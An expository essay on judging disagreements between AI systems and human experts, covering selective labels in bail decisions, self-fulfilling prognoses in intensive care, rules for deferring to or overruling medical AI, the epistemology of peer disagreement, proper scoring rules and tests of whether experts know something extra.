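In all these results, decisions are scored only on what the person would do if released, not on what they would do under cash bail. An earlier version of the paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), acknowledges this limitation and describes three kinds of arrestee. "Safe" arrestees won't offend whatever the judge decides, "preventable" ones will offend only if released, and "risky" ones will offend either way. The loss table counts cash bail for a risky arrestee as correct, although it wouldn't prevent the offense.

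This matters a lot in Dane County, where Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail changes the behavior of only about 5% of arrestees. Their best guess at why the PSA had no effect on crime is that bail changes so few people's behavior and that the PSA's scores did not separate high-risk people from low-risk people very well.

If the 5% figure is right, it also helps to fill in the missing outcomes, because most people given cash bail would have behaved the same on a signature bond. Of the 238 people to whom the judge gave cash bail without seeing the PSA, 185 had no new arrest. Bail could have prevented a new arrest for at most about 47 of them (5% of the 943 cases). Needless bail would then make up 15% to 20% of the judge's cases, a much narrower range than the 0% to 25% that the counts alone allow. But the narrower range depends on an estimate that needs stronger assumptions than the trial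 itself.

### Predictions that bring about the outcome

In intensive care, a decision can also produce an outcome that seems to confirm it. Many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. When doctors see no chance of awakening, most families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of recovery below 1% and an AI system puts it at 20%. The patient would die after the withdrawal whichever estimate was better, so the death would not show that the doctor was right, and only continued treatment could have tested the two estimates.

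*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which each death after life support is withdrawn strengthens doctors' belief that similar patients cannot recover, which leads to more withdrawals. An AI system trained on the same records, with every such death counted as a failure to recover, would largely learn to predict when doctors withdraw life support.

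A prediction model can itself start such a cycle. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The hospital uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and it treats only the patients predicted to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

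Nobody might notice this harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the patients have slow tumors and half have fast ones, and that when everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of those with slow tumors and 40% of those with fast tumors survive six months. Under the new policy, survival among patients with fast tumors drops to 20%. A common measure of a model's accuracy, the AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model looks better, with its AUROC rising from 0.60 to 0.71, because the policy has shortened the lives of patients who already had the worse prognosis.

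The reverse happens if a model correctly warns of heart attacks and doctors prevent them, because its predictions will then look less accurate than they did before deployment. A doctor who disagreed with the warning could point to the healthy patient as proof that the AI was wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that no one can tell from a model's accuracy after deployment whether it helps patients without also knowing how doctors treated patients before and after it was deployed.

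### Asking experts about the outcome nobody saw

Elmer and colleagues tried to replace the missing outcomes with expert judgment. Of 2,391 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest at one American hospital, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. They included the last two groups because doctors might have limited those patients' treatment too.

Thirty-eight specialists reviewed these deaths by video conference, in groups of three or four. They saw a structured summary of each case with the original brain scans and recordings, and could ask for more details from the patient's records. Each then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left the hospital alive if life support had continued. They answered on a seven-step scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not." The reviews took the specialists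 more than 1,000 hours in total.

In 63.8% of cases, at least one specialist put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, a threshold that doctors in earlier research had considered important. All the specialists did so in only 15.9% of cases, and they were split in 47.9%. At least one specialist put the chance at 10% or more in 14.2% of cases.

These estimates are better than assuming that every patient who died was beyond help, but hindsight may have lowered them, because the specialists knew that the patients had died. The specialists had also learned their profession in the same cycle of withdrawal and death, which may have influenced their estimates.

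As a check, the researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the specialists the outcome. The specialists typically rated these patients as more likely than not to recover, and gave no estimate below the 25–50% range. The specialists can therefore recognize patients who do well, but this does not show that their estimates of 1% or 5% are accurate for patients who died.

The method used to fill in missing outcomes can change what an AI system recommends. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) trained models on patients from the same hospital using ten methods, some based on past decisions and others on the specialists' estimates. The models performed about equally well on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted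 more than 10%. A hospital would therefore have little basis in the test results for choosing one model over another, even though the choice could change the recommendation about whether to continue a patient's treatment.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests reporting two scores. One compares a model's predictions with what happened to the 1,068 patients whose outcomes are known. The other compares its predictions for the remaining 1,429 patients with the average of the specialists' estimates, which the paper treats as a record of expert belief and not as the truth.

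One model, trained only on known outcomes, had an AUROC of 0.882. Another, trained to follow the specialists closely on patients with unknown outcomes, had almost the same AUROC, 0.884. But on those patients, the first model differed from the specialists by 41 percentage points on average and the second by 5.

The first model predicted much higher chances of recovery, probably because 68% of the patients in its training data had recovered. Matching the specialists made the second model's predictions too low for patients with known outcomes. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, where lower is better) was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first model. Giving each of those patients a 68% chance of recovery would have scored about 0.218.

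If the first model disagrees with a doctor about a patient whose life support is then withdrawn, its good record on patients whose outcomes are known is weak evidence that the model is right, because those patients were different from this one. The specialists' estimates are more relevant, but they come from the same profession as the doctor. They can show that the doctor's view was unusual among experts, but not that the patient would have lived.

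### Harms that people notice and rescues they miss

Even when an outcome is visible, people may notice the AI's part in it only if it was bad. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) begins with the self-driving taxis that Cruise, a General Motors company, ran in San Francisco. In September 2023, a report found that they had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than comparable human-driven taxis. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked the person into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet and causing critical injuries.

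After a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, California withdrew the company's permit. General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere and gave up the business about a year later. Lehner and Yeo argue that the accident did not refute the safety figures, but that it had special force because a human driver would not have dragged the pedestrian. Accidents that the taxis avoided had no victims to report them. California's regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, a second issue that Lehner and Yeo do not mention.

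They model the problem using the example of an AI system that helps clinicians look for cancer in medical images. In most cases the clinician would reach the same conclusion with or without it. The table shows the 195 cases in every 1,000 where the AI changes the conclusion. All the numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| What the AI changes | Cases per 1,000 | Chance that someone discovers the AI's role | Extra value if discovered |
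|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician finds a cancer they would have missed | 25 | 1% | +5 |
| Clinician misses a cancer they would have found | 10 | 80% | −30 |
| Clinician clears a healthy patient they would have flagged | 90 | 1% | +5 |
| Clinician flags a healthy patient they would have cleared | 70 | 10% | −2 |

A missed cancer often leads to a review, which may conclude that the clinician would have found it without the AI, but a correct diagnosis gives nobody a reason to investigate. Suppose the AI rescues 25 patients for every 10 it harms, and people discover 80% of the harms but only 1% of the rescues. Anyone judging by the discovered cases would then see 32 harms for every rescue.

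Lehner and Yeo then calculate the expected benefit per patient. They give a found cancer a value of 2, a missed cancer −10, a false alarm −1 and a correct all-clear 1. The AI raises the average from 0.18 to 0.40 because the clinician makes fewer errors of both kinds. But the hospital also bears the consequences of the discovered cases, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. These extra values in the table average −0.25 per patient, almost all of it from the eight discovered harms. That leaves the hospital with 0.15, less than the 0.18 it had without the AI, although its patients are better off.

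The result is sensitive to the chosen numbers. If people discovered 70% of the missed cancers instead of 80%, the AI would be barely worth using for the hospital. If they discovered the 25 rescues as often as the 10 harms, the hospital's figure would be 0.25. The review can also be wrong, since hindsight makes it easy to believe that the clinician would have seen the cancer without help. That mistake would make the AI seem to cause even more harm than it does.

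Lehner and Yeo apply the same reasoning to parole, which has the problem of selective labels. Suppose a parole board replaces its old risk algorithm with a more accurate one. If the new algorithm clears someone who then commits a serious crime, journalists can discover that the old one would have kept that person in prison. If it keeps someone in prison who would have committed a crime, there is no crime to report, so every story about the change is likely to be negative.

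Running both algorithms side by side would make the comparison fairer. If the old algorithm recommended parole, the new one advised against it, and the board released the prisoner, a serious crime by that person would now count against the old algorithm. But if the board kept someone in prison who would have lived peacefully outside, that outcome would still not appear in either algorithm's record.

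## Rules for who should give way when AI and expert disagree

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system usually has to act before anyone knows the outcome. Writers on medical ethics have proposed three rules: the doctor defers to the AI, the doctor may overrule it, or a second doctor breaks the tie. A rule can be sensible even though it sometimes selects the wrong recommendation, so following it does not show who was right.

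### The argument for each rule

Deferring to an AI system can look like an extension of ordinary practice. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist, who knows more and makes fewer mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch assume that AI systems will eventually surpass specialists in both respects. Doctors would then have a duty to follow the systems unless something outweighed that duty, such as practical know-how that nobody can encode in a system. Bjerring and Busch also warn that a doctor who follows a system nobody understands cannot explain the decision to the patient.

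Their argument makes the demanding assumption that the AI has more of the relevant evidence than the doctor and is also more accurate. They note that in one study of eye scans, the gap between an AI system and clinicians narrowed considerably when the clinicians could also use patients' histories and notes.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a more cautious defense of deference by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and an AI system that reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. The dermatologist cannot see how the AI reached its answer, so she has little basis for weighing it. They suggest that deferring to the AI would be reasonable because it probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

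Official guidance tends to let the human make the final decision. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the World Health Organization wants clinicians to be able to override AI decisions. The main argument is that whoever is accountable for a decision should control it. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should.

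Pozzi and colleagues object that giving people the power to overrule an AI doesn't establish when they should use it. A doctor who simply distrusts algorithms could reject a reliable one. They point to a 2015 accident at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where a person overruled a roller coaster's computerized safety system and five people suffered serious injuries. They acknowledge that few comparable medical cases are on record.

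Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose the third rule, the "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes a diagnosis and the AI checks it. The doctor goes ahead if the AI's result matches the diagnosis, but a second doctor must give an opinion if it conflicts. Where no doctors are available, Kempt and Nagel accept that the need for care can justify relying on an AI system alone.

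Kempt and Nagel start from how doctors handle disagreements with each other. Each gives reasons, either can persuade the other, and both share responsibility for the result. Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI system can neither exchange reasons nor take responsibility. Some tools show which features of a case influenced the system's output, but doctors must interpret those features using their own assumptions. If a doctor adjusted the system's settings until its answer seemed sensible, the answer would no longer be a check on the doctor.

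Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a doctor's diagnosis, then dies before anyone can discuss it. They think the doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer be responsible for it. But the diagnosis is no less likely to be correct after the colleague's death, so their rule protects responsibility and the exchange of reasons rather than accuracy.

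Part of the argument is out of date, because current language models can give reasons, respond to objections and change their answers. However, their stated reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. The models still cannot take professional responsibility for a patient.

The rule also depends on the doctor deciding first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel warn that a doctor might look at the AI's answer and then construct a diagnosis to match. One remedy they suggest is a system that responds only to a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

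### What makes two parties peers

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally well placed to answer it. Thomas Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), requires peers to have the same evidence and to be equal in qualities such as intelligence and freedom from bias. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that those qualities can describe an AI system. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) gives a test that is easier to apply. Someone is your peer if, before the dispute, you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

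David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), gives an example of why a peer's disagreement should matter. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. The first friend should become much less confident in $43, because at least one of them has made a mistake and she has no reason to think it was the other. To dismiss $45, she needs a reason that doesn't rely on her own sum, which is now in doubt. Knowing that her friend is exhausted would be such a reason. If her friend's answer were $450, more than the whole bill, she could reasonably reject it.

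Elga adds that favouring your own opinion just because it is yours has an absurd result. After a hundred disagreements with a peer, you would conclude that you had been right in most of them, and were therefore the better judge, without having checked any of the answers. A doctor who overrules an AI system in every disagreement and never checks who was right could become convinced in the same way that they are the better judge.

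On Elga's *equal weight view*, peers should give each other's opinions as much weight as their own. A simple way to do this is to average their probabilities, as *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes for a doctor and an algorithm. In the clinic example, averaging the AI's 10% and the doctor's 3% gives 6.5%, which still favours referral. The doctor's estimate would need about three times the weight of the AI's to justify sending the patient home.

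Kelly objects that averaging ignores the quality of each person's reasoning. If the evidence supports 3% and the doctor has read it correctly, moving to 6.5% makes the estimate worse. Two people who have both misread the evidence don't become reasonable by averaging their estimates. The usual reply is that the doctor, as a party to the disagreement, can't tell who has misread the evidence. A reviewer who examines the file later may be able to, so Kelly's objection is stronger for judging a past disagreement than for deciding what to do during one.

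A doctor who has extra information should not simply defer to the AI, even if the AI is superior. Elga uses the word "guru" for someone whose judgment you trust more than your own but who lacks facts that you have. You should adopt the opinion the guru would hold if they knew those facts. The doctor should therefore use the estimate the AI would give with the reassuring sign included, rather than its original 10%.

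### Choosing between experts without being one

A patient, hospital manager or judge may have to choose between a doctor and an AI without being able to assess the medical question. Alvin Goldman calls this kind of choice the novice/two-expert problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). *The Deception of Certainty* applies the term to conflicts between physicians and AI systems, although the physician is then one of the two experts rather than the novice.

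Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- **The arguments each side gives.** A novice may not understand them but can notice whether one side answers the other's objections. This is weak evidence, because a fluent speaker can seem to win, and language models are fluent even when they are wrong.
- **What other experts think.** Their agreement helps only if they did not all get their opinion from the same place.
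- **Credentials.** A doctor has a licence and an AI system may have regulatory approval, but neither concerns the patient in question.
- **Interests and biases.** A vendor profits when hospitals use its system, and a doctor may order tests out of fear of a lawsuit.
- **Past record.** A novice who cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still look at the sky on the day.

Counting opinions can mislead when they are not independent. Goldman imagines a follower who believes whatever a guru believes, whether or not it is true. Once you know the guru's opinion, the follower's opinion gives you no further evidence.

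A second doctor's opinion may not help settle a disagreement between a doctor and an AI, because the two doctors may make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor says a patient is healthy and an AI says the patient is ill. Each is right 80% of the time, and illness and health seemed equally likely beforehand. Their opinions cancel out, leaving a 50% chance that the patient is healthy. A second doctor, also right 80% of the time, then agrees with the first. If the second doctor's errors are independent of the others', the chance that the patient is healthy rises to 80%. If the second doctor would repeat any mistake the first one made, it stays at 50%.

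An AI trained on experts' labels partly summarizes what those experts would say. When it disagrees with a doctor, that is useful evidence that the doctor's reading is unusual, which supports Grote and Berens's case for deference. But the AI may also have learned any mistakes the experts share. If the second doctor had the same training as those experts and sides with the AI, their two votes partly repeat the same opinion.

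According to *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, clinicians' errors are largely individual, while a model's errors can affect whole groups of patients at every hospital that uses it. If that is right, a second doctor is a better check on the first than a second copy of the AI is on the original, because the copy would share the original's errors. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment overlooked a similar dependence.

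### The pulmonary embolism case

Pozzi and colleagues test the three rules on an invented patient. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a rapid heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. Up to 30% of people with an untreated embolism die. But clots this small may not always need treatment, especially in patients prone to bleeding, and the guidelines give no definite answer.

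A hypothetical AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants (blood thinners). It performs about as well as human clinicians, and the hospital has used it for more than five years. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, instead recommends close monitoring without drugs. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her of bad experiences with anticoagulants.

Deferring to PE-TER would mean giving the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues object that researchers often exaggerate the accuracy of medical AI, and that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment. The first objection weakens as AI systems improve, but the second doesn't, because Parker would still have to consider what the patient wants and fears. The case is a poor test of Bjerring and Busch's argument, though, because PE-TER is neither superior to the doctor nor better informed, and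 they require deference to a system that is both.

If Parker overrules PE-TER, the patient gets monitoring. Pozzi and colleagues worry that Parker would lose the benefit of PE-TER's recommendation, which might have led her to reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulants with a lower risk of bleeding. They say the overruling approach in official guidance seems to leave no room for this compromise. This criticism seems too harsh, since a doctor with the final say can choose the short course, though the guidance doesn't help her decide whether she should.

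Calling a second doctor could delay urgent treatment, and that doctor might recommend a third option, such as drugs that dissolve the clot. The delay seems less serious here than Pozzi and colleagues suggest, because the patient is stable and Parker's plan is to wait and watch. But there could still be three different recommendations, and Kempt and Nagel's rule does not cover that case.

### Disagreements that authority cannot settle

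Pozzi and colleagues think that all three rules make the same mistake of looking for an authority. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, under which an authority's opinion gives you a reason to disregard the other evidence. They think neither PE-TER nor Parker should have that status. PE-TER's recommendation is one piece of evidence to consider alongside the patient's condition and history, and treating Parker as the authority would risk wasting that evidence.

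They would first ask why the recommendations differ, considering much the same causes as in the clinic example. One is that the recommendations guard against different harms, PE-TER's against the clot and Parker's against bleeding. Knowing whether Parker or PE-TER is more accurate would not show how much risk of bleeding this patient should accept.

In the example, Pozzi and colleagues describe PE-TER both as able to adjust its advice for bleeding risk and as possibly relying mainly on the scan. Parker would need to find out which is true. If PE-TER did not have the patient's history of bleeding, she could enter it and see whether the recommendation changed.

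Whether the short course is a good compromise depends on the numbers. As an invented example, suppose serious harm from the clot has a loss of 100. The full dose prevents that harm but has an expected loss of 6 from bleeding. The short course prevents four-fifths of the harm and has an expected loss of 2 from bleeding.

| Chance of serious harm if untreated | Full dose | Short course | Monitoring | Lowest expected loss |
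|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Parker's estimate) | 6 | 2.4 | 2 | Monitoring |
| 13.5% (average) | 6 | 4.7 | 13.5 | Short course |
| 25% (PE-TER's estimate) | 6 | 7 | 25 | Full dose |

If Parker and PE-TER are peers who differ only over this probability, the short course is the right choice, although neither of them recommended it. But if the short course prevented only two-fifths of the harm, its expected loss at 13.5% would be 10.1, and the full dose would be better. So averaging two probabilities can be reasonable even when a treatment halfway between the two recommendations is not.

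Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement, and they leave more explicit criteria to future research. They see disagreement as a useful sign of uncertainty that should prompt doctors to gather more evidence, repeat a test or adjust a dose. This is good advice when there is time, but Parker still has to make a choice that day, even if the choice is to monitor.

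The patient's part in that choice is also unsettled. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, ask whether doctors should tell patients about the disagreement and how patients' preferences should count. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients cannot reasonably arbitrate between a doctor and an AI system when they cannot assess either. That is a good reason not to ask patients whether the doctor's or the AI system's probability is better, but they can still say how much they fear another bleed.

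### Whether agreement needs a justification too

Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a doctor whose diagnosis matches the AI's doesn't need to do anything more. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justification as much as disagreement does. Two parties can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Doctors can check for this by comparing their reasons with each other, but not with those of an opaque AI system. Jongsma and Sand infer that the rule should also require another doctor's opinion when the doctor and the AI agree. That would remove the time savings that hospitals expect from AI, and Jongsma and Sand consider this a possible reason to reject the rule.

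The inference goes too far. A doctor can have a good reason to rely on the AI's agreement without consulting anyone else, because two parties with independent errors are seldom both wrong. How often both are wrong depends on how independent their errors are. The table assumes 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses, with the doctor and the AI each right in 900.

| Result | Independent errors | Half of each party's errors shared |
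|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| They disagree | 180 | 100 |

If the AI's errors are independent of the first doctor's, a second doctor who reviews only their disagreements sees 90 of the first doctor's 100 mistakes. Reviewing the 820 cases where they agree would expose at most ten more, so it makes sense that Kempt and Nagel treat agreement and disagreement differently. If the AI shares half of the first doctor's errors, the second doctor sees only 50 of the 100 mistakes, and one in 18 agreements is wrong. The AI's agreement may also make the first doctor more confident in those mistakes, a problem Pozzi and colleagues call "false confirmation".

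Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement can hide errors shared by a doctor and an AI, but a hospital can estimate how many there are without reviewing every case. It could have a second doctor examine a random sample of the cases where the first doctor and the AI agreed, without seeing either diagnosis.

### What each rule shows about who was right

Always deferring to the AI can be the best policy even if the doctor is often right when they disagree. Suppose that an AI is right in 95% of yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor in 90%, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases they disagree 140 times, and the doctor is right in 45 of those, or 32%. If nothing available at the time distinguishes those 45 cases from the rest, deferring to the AI is right in all 140 judged by what was known then, but wrong in 45 judged by the correct diagnosis. If the doctor has noticed something that does distinguish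 some of the 45, deferring in those cases may be wrong by both standards.

The power to overrule determines who decides, but it gives no standard for judging whether the decision is right. Parker can be fully entitled to choose monitoring and still choose badly. Her legal liability for that choice is a separate matter.

A second doctor's opinion is only evidence about which recommendation was right, and its strength depends on how accurate and independent that doctor is. If the second doctor agrees with Parker, the hospital has followed Kempt and Nagel's procedure and has two people who can explain the decision, but both may have underestimated the danger of the clot.

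Under the equal weight view, a reviewer can judge before the outcome is known whether each party responded properly to the disagreement. In the clinic, the doctor estimated 3% and learned that an equally reliable AI estimated 10%. Without an independent reason to discount the AI's estimate, the doctor should have moved well above 3%. On this view, the doctor was wrong to ignore the AI, even if 3% was the better estimate. How far the doctor should have moved depends on how reliable each had been in similar cases.

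## Using past accuracy to judge a present disagreement

Suppose a hospital's records show that its AI system was right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses and its doctors in 850. If the two disagree about the next patient, the AI's chance of being right is probably lower than 90%, because most of its 900 correct answers came in cases where the doctors gave the same answer.

### Accuracy where the two disagree

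Suppose the AI and the doctors disagreed in 150 of the 1,000 cases. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them was right in each of those cases. The AI had 50 more correct answers in total, and that lead must come entirely from the disagreements, so the AI was right in 100 of them (67%) and the doctors in 50.

This figure depends on how often the AI and the doctors disagree, not just on their overall accuracies. With the accuracies in this example, they could disagree anywhere from 50 to 250 times.

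| Disagreements in 1,000 cases | AI right | Doctors right | AI's accuracy when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (fewest possible) | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 220 (independent errors) | 135 | 85 | 61% |
| 250 (most possible) | 150 | 100 | 60% |

Even when the AI has been right in 67% of past disputes, the hospital may do better to follow the doctor. If a doctor says a patient is ill, the AI says the patient is healthy, and doctors have been right in a third of such disputes, the patient has a 33% chance of being ill. That is far above the 4.8% referral threshold in the clinic example, so the doctor's referral is the better decision even though the AI is probably right about the diagnosis.

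A subgroup can also reverse the result. Here are the same 150 disagreements, divided by whether the patient had previously had lung surgery:

| Patients | Disagreements | AI right | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lung surgery | 120 | 92 | 28 |
| Previous lung surgery | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| All | 150 | 100 | 50 |

For a patient with previous lung surgery, the relevant record is the 30 past disagreements about such patients, in which the doctors were right 22 times and the AI 8 times. But anyone who searches through enough subgroups will find some where the overall result is reversed only by luck. If the hospital divided all 150 disagreements at random into 25 groups of six, the doctors would be right in most of the cases in two or three of those groups. A reversal is more convincing if someone had reason to expect it beforehand, such as scars that confuse the AI, or if it appears again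 in new cases.

Many hospitals could not draw up these tables. Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva (2021), in *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts’ Decision Quality*, note that establishing the correct answer, for example by convening a panel of physicians, usually costs too much to do for more than a few of an expert's decisions. Each patient also tends to see only one expert, so a doctor who gets the difficult cases can look worse than a less able colleague. Their method estimates each expert's accuracy by combining the few checked decisions with patterns a model learns from the many unchecked ones.

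### Calibration and scoring rules

Counting correct answers doesn't show how confident each party was. If both state probabilities, a reviewer can check their *calibration*, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated doctor gives patients a 10% risk of being ill, about 10% of them turn out to be ill.

Two well-calibrated parties can disagree about a patient. In the clinic, the AI gives all such patients 10%, while a doctor who can check for the reassuring sign gives half of them 3% and the rest 17%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the doctor's estimates better separate low-risk patients from high-risk ones. So the AI's good calibration is no reason to prefer its 10% to the doctor's 3%.

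The Brier score, which squares each forecast's error, reflects both qualities, and lower scores are better. The AI's expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. The doctor's is slightly better at about 0.085, the average of 0.03 × 0.97 and 0.17 × 0.83.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters predict the same events. One question was whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. According to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the professionals gave this a 78% chance and the bots 20%, and Musk did not attend.

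| Forecast | Brier score, since Musk did not attend | Brier score if Musk had attended |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 78% | 0.78² = 0.608 | 0.22² = 0.048 |
| Bots, 20% | 0.20² = 0.040 | 0.80² = 0.640 |

The bots did far better on this question, but Metaculus selected it as one of the bots' biggest wins. Another of those wins shows why a good score on one question can mislead, because the bots had the better forecast but worse evidence for it. The professionals gave a 0.7% chance that a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a forecasting contest, while the bots gave 81%, and a Metaculus bot did finish in the top 100. The professionals knew that the Metaculus bots in the contest were ranked 277th and 299th at the time. The bots making the forecast had failed to find those ranks and were simply optimistic about AI.

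The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. If someone believes p and reports r, their expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when r equals p. A doctor who believes the probability is 10% expects a score of 0.090 if she reports 10% and 0.100 if she reports 0%. Scoring the plain gap instead of its square would reward exaggeration, because the same doctor would expect 0.18 for reporting 10% and 0.10 for reporting 0%.

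Many other rules are proper, including the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) notes that proper rules all reward honesty but differ in how much they reward the work of making an estimate more precise.

Forecasters with similar Brier scores can make very different decisions. Suppose the true risk is 10%, the AI says 10%, and the doctor keeps saying 3%. The doctor's expected score is only 0.005 worse than the AI's. But the referral threshold lies between 3% and 10%, so the doctor sends those patients home, which more than doubles their expected loss. A hospital deciding whose recommendations to follow should therefore also compare the losses that result from them.

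### The broken-leg case

A track record describes past cases, and an expert may notice something that makes the present one different. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula based on a professor's age, field and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. A sensible person who then learned that the professor had just broken his leg would abandon the formula's prediction, however good its record.

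The broken leg is a strong reason to overrule the formula because the formula did not include it and its effect is obvious. Most reasons are weaker. If the formula is right nine times in ten, the odds start at 9 to 1 against its being wrong in a particular case. For a clue to make an error more likely than not, it must be more than nine times as common when the formula fails as when it succeeds. A broken leg easily meets that standard, unlike a vague sense that the professor seems tired.

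Meehl did not mean the example to justify overruling formulas in general. In a 1989 article in *Science*, he and the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical prediction find too many exceptions, and that they are wrong more often than right when they depart from it. The natural way to test an expert's exceptions is therefore to check the cases where the expert and the formula disagreed. When both kinds of error do equal harm, a doctor's overrides help only if more than half of them are right.

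### Testing whether experts know something extra

An expert can have a worse record than an algorithm and still have information the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an invented example. The outcome is the sum of a recorded fact X (between −2 and 2), an unrecorded fact U (between −1 and 1), and random noise with a variance of 1. The algorithm uses only X, but uses it perfectly. The expert sees both X and U but counts each only as +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. The expert's judgment also varies at random, with a variance of 1.

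The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33, with 1 from the noise and 1/3 from not knowing U. The expert's is 2.67, with 1 from the noise, 1 from inconsistency, and 1/3 for each of the two facts, X and U, because the expert treats them crudely. The expert's error is twice as large, but the expert's forecast contains a clue to U that no algorithm can get from X. Adding that clue to the algorithm's forecast would reduce its error to about 1.21.

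The researchers' procedure, ExpertTest, looks for such clues in real records. It needs the facts available to the algorithm, the expert's past decisions and the outcomes, and it has four steps:

1. Pair up cases that are identical, or nearly so, on every fact available to the algorithm.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the expert's two decisions, so that each case gets the decision the expert made about the other. Count the errors again, and repeat the whole step many times, for example 1,000.
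4. Find how often the swapped decisions did at least as well as the real ones. If they rarely did, the expert was probably using something outside the recorded facts.

An expert who uses only the recorded facts cannot tell the two cases in a pair apart. Any difference between the two decisions is then random, and swapping them should not increase errors on average. If swapping usually does increase errors, the expert could tell the cases apart.

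Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard checklist, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates these patients' risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted admission as the correct decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients met at least one of these criteria.

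| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Patients needing care who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors had the lowest accuracy in the table. The most accurate rule, admitting patients who score above 7, would have sent home more than a quarter of those who needed care. On these figures, the doctors' choices are better than that rule if missing a patient who needs care is more than about three times as bad as a needless admission. The doctors compare less well with the rules that use lower cut-offs, which would have admitted almost as many of the patients who needed care and fewer who didn't.

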